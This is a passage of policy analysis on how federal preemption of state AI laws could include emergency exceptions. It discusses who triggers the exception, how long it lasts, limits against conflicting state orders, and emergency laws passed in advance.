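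Federal law lets California set its own car emission standards if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver, but the first Trump administration withdrew one of these waivers in 2019. An AI exception that depended on the commerce secretary would also leave states reliant on a federal official, and a secretary who had ignored the danger would be unlikely to announce that a disaster had occurred. The law could instead let a state act once its governor certifies the facts, and let the company challenge them in court afterward.

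A 90-day exception to preemption would be too short for many states, because their legislatures are out of session for half the year. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years. A two-year exception would give every state at least one regular session in which to act.

If preemption had an exception letting states issue orders during an AI crisis, developers would reasonably fear 50 conflicting orders. Congress could limit the exception to the type of model or danger involved, and require states to follow any federal order already in force.

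Congress could also let states pass emergency laws in advance that would take effect only after the trigger. Legislators could then hold hearings and fix mistakes before a disaster, and companies would know what to expect. Developers would still have a single set of rules in normal times. Both House texts would need new wording to permit this, because they bar states from adopting the preempted laws as well as enforcing them.
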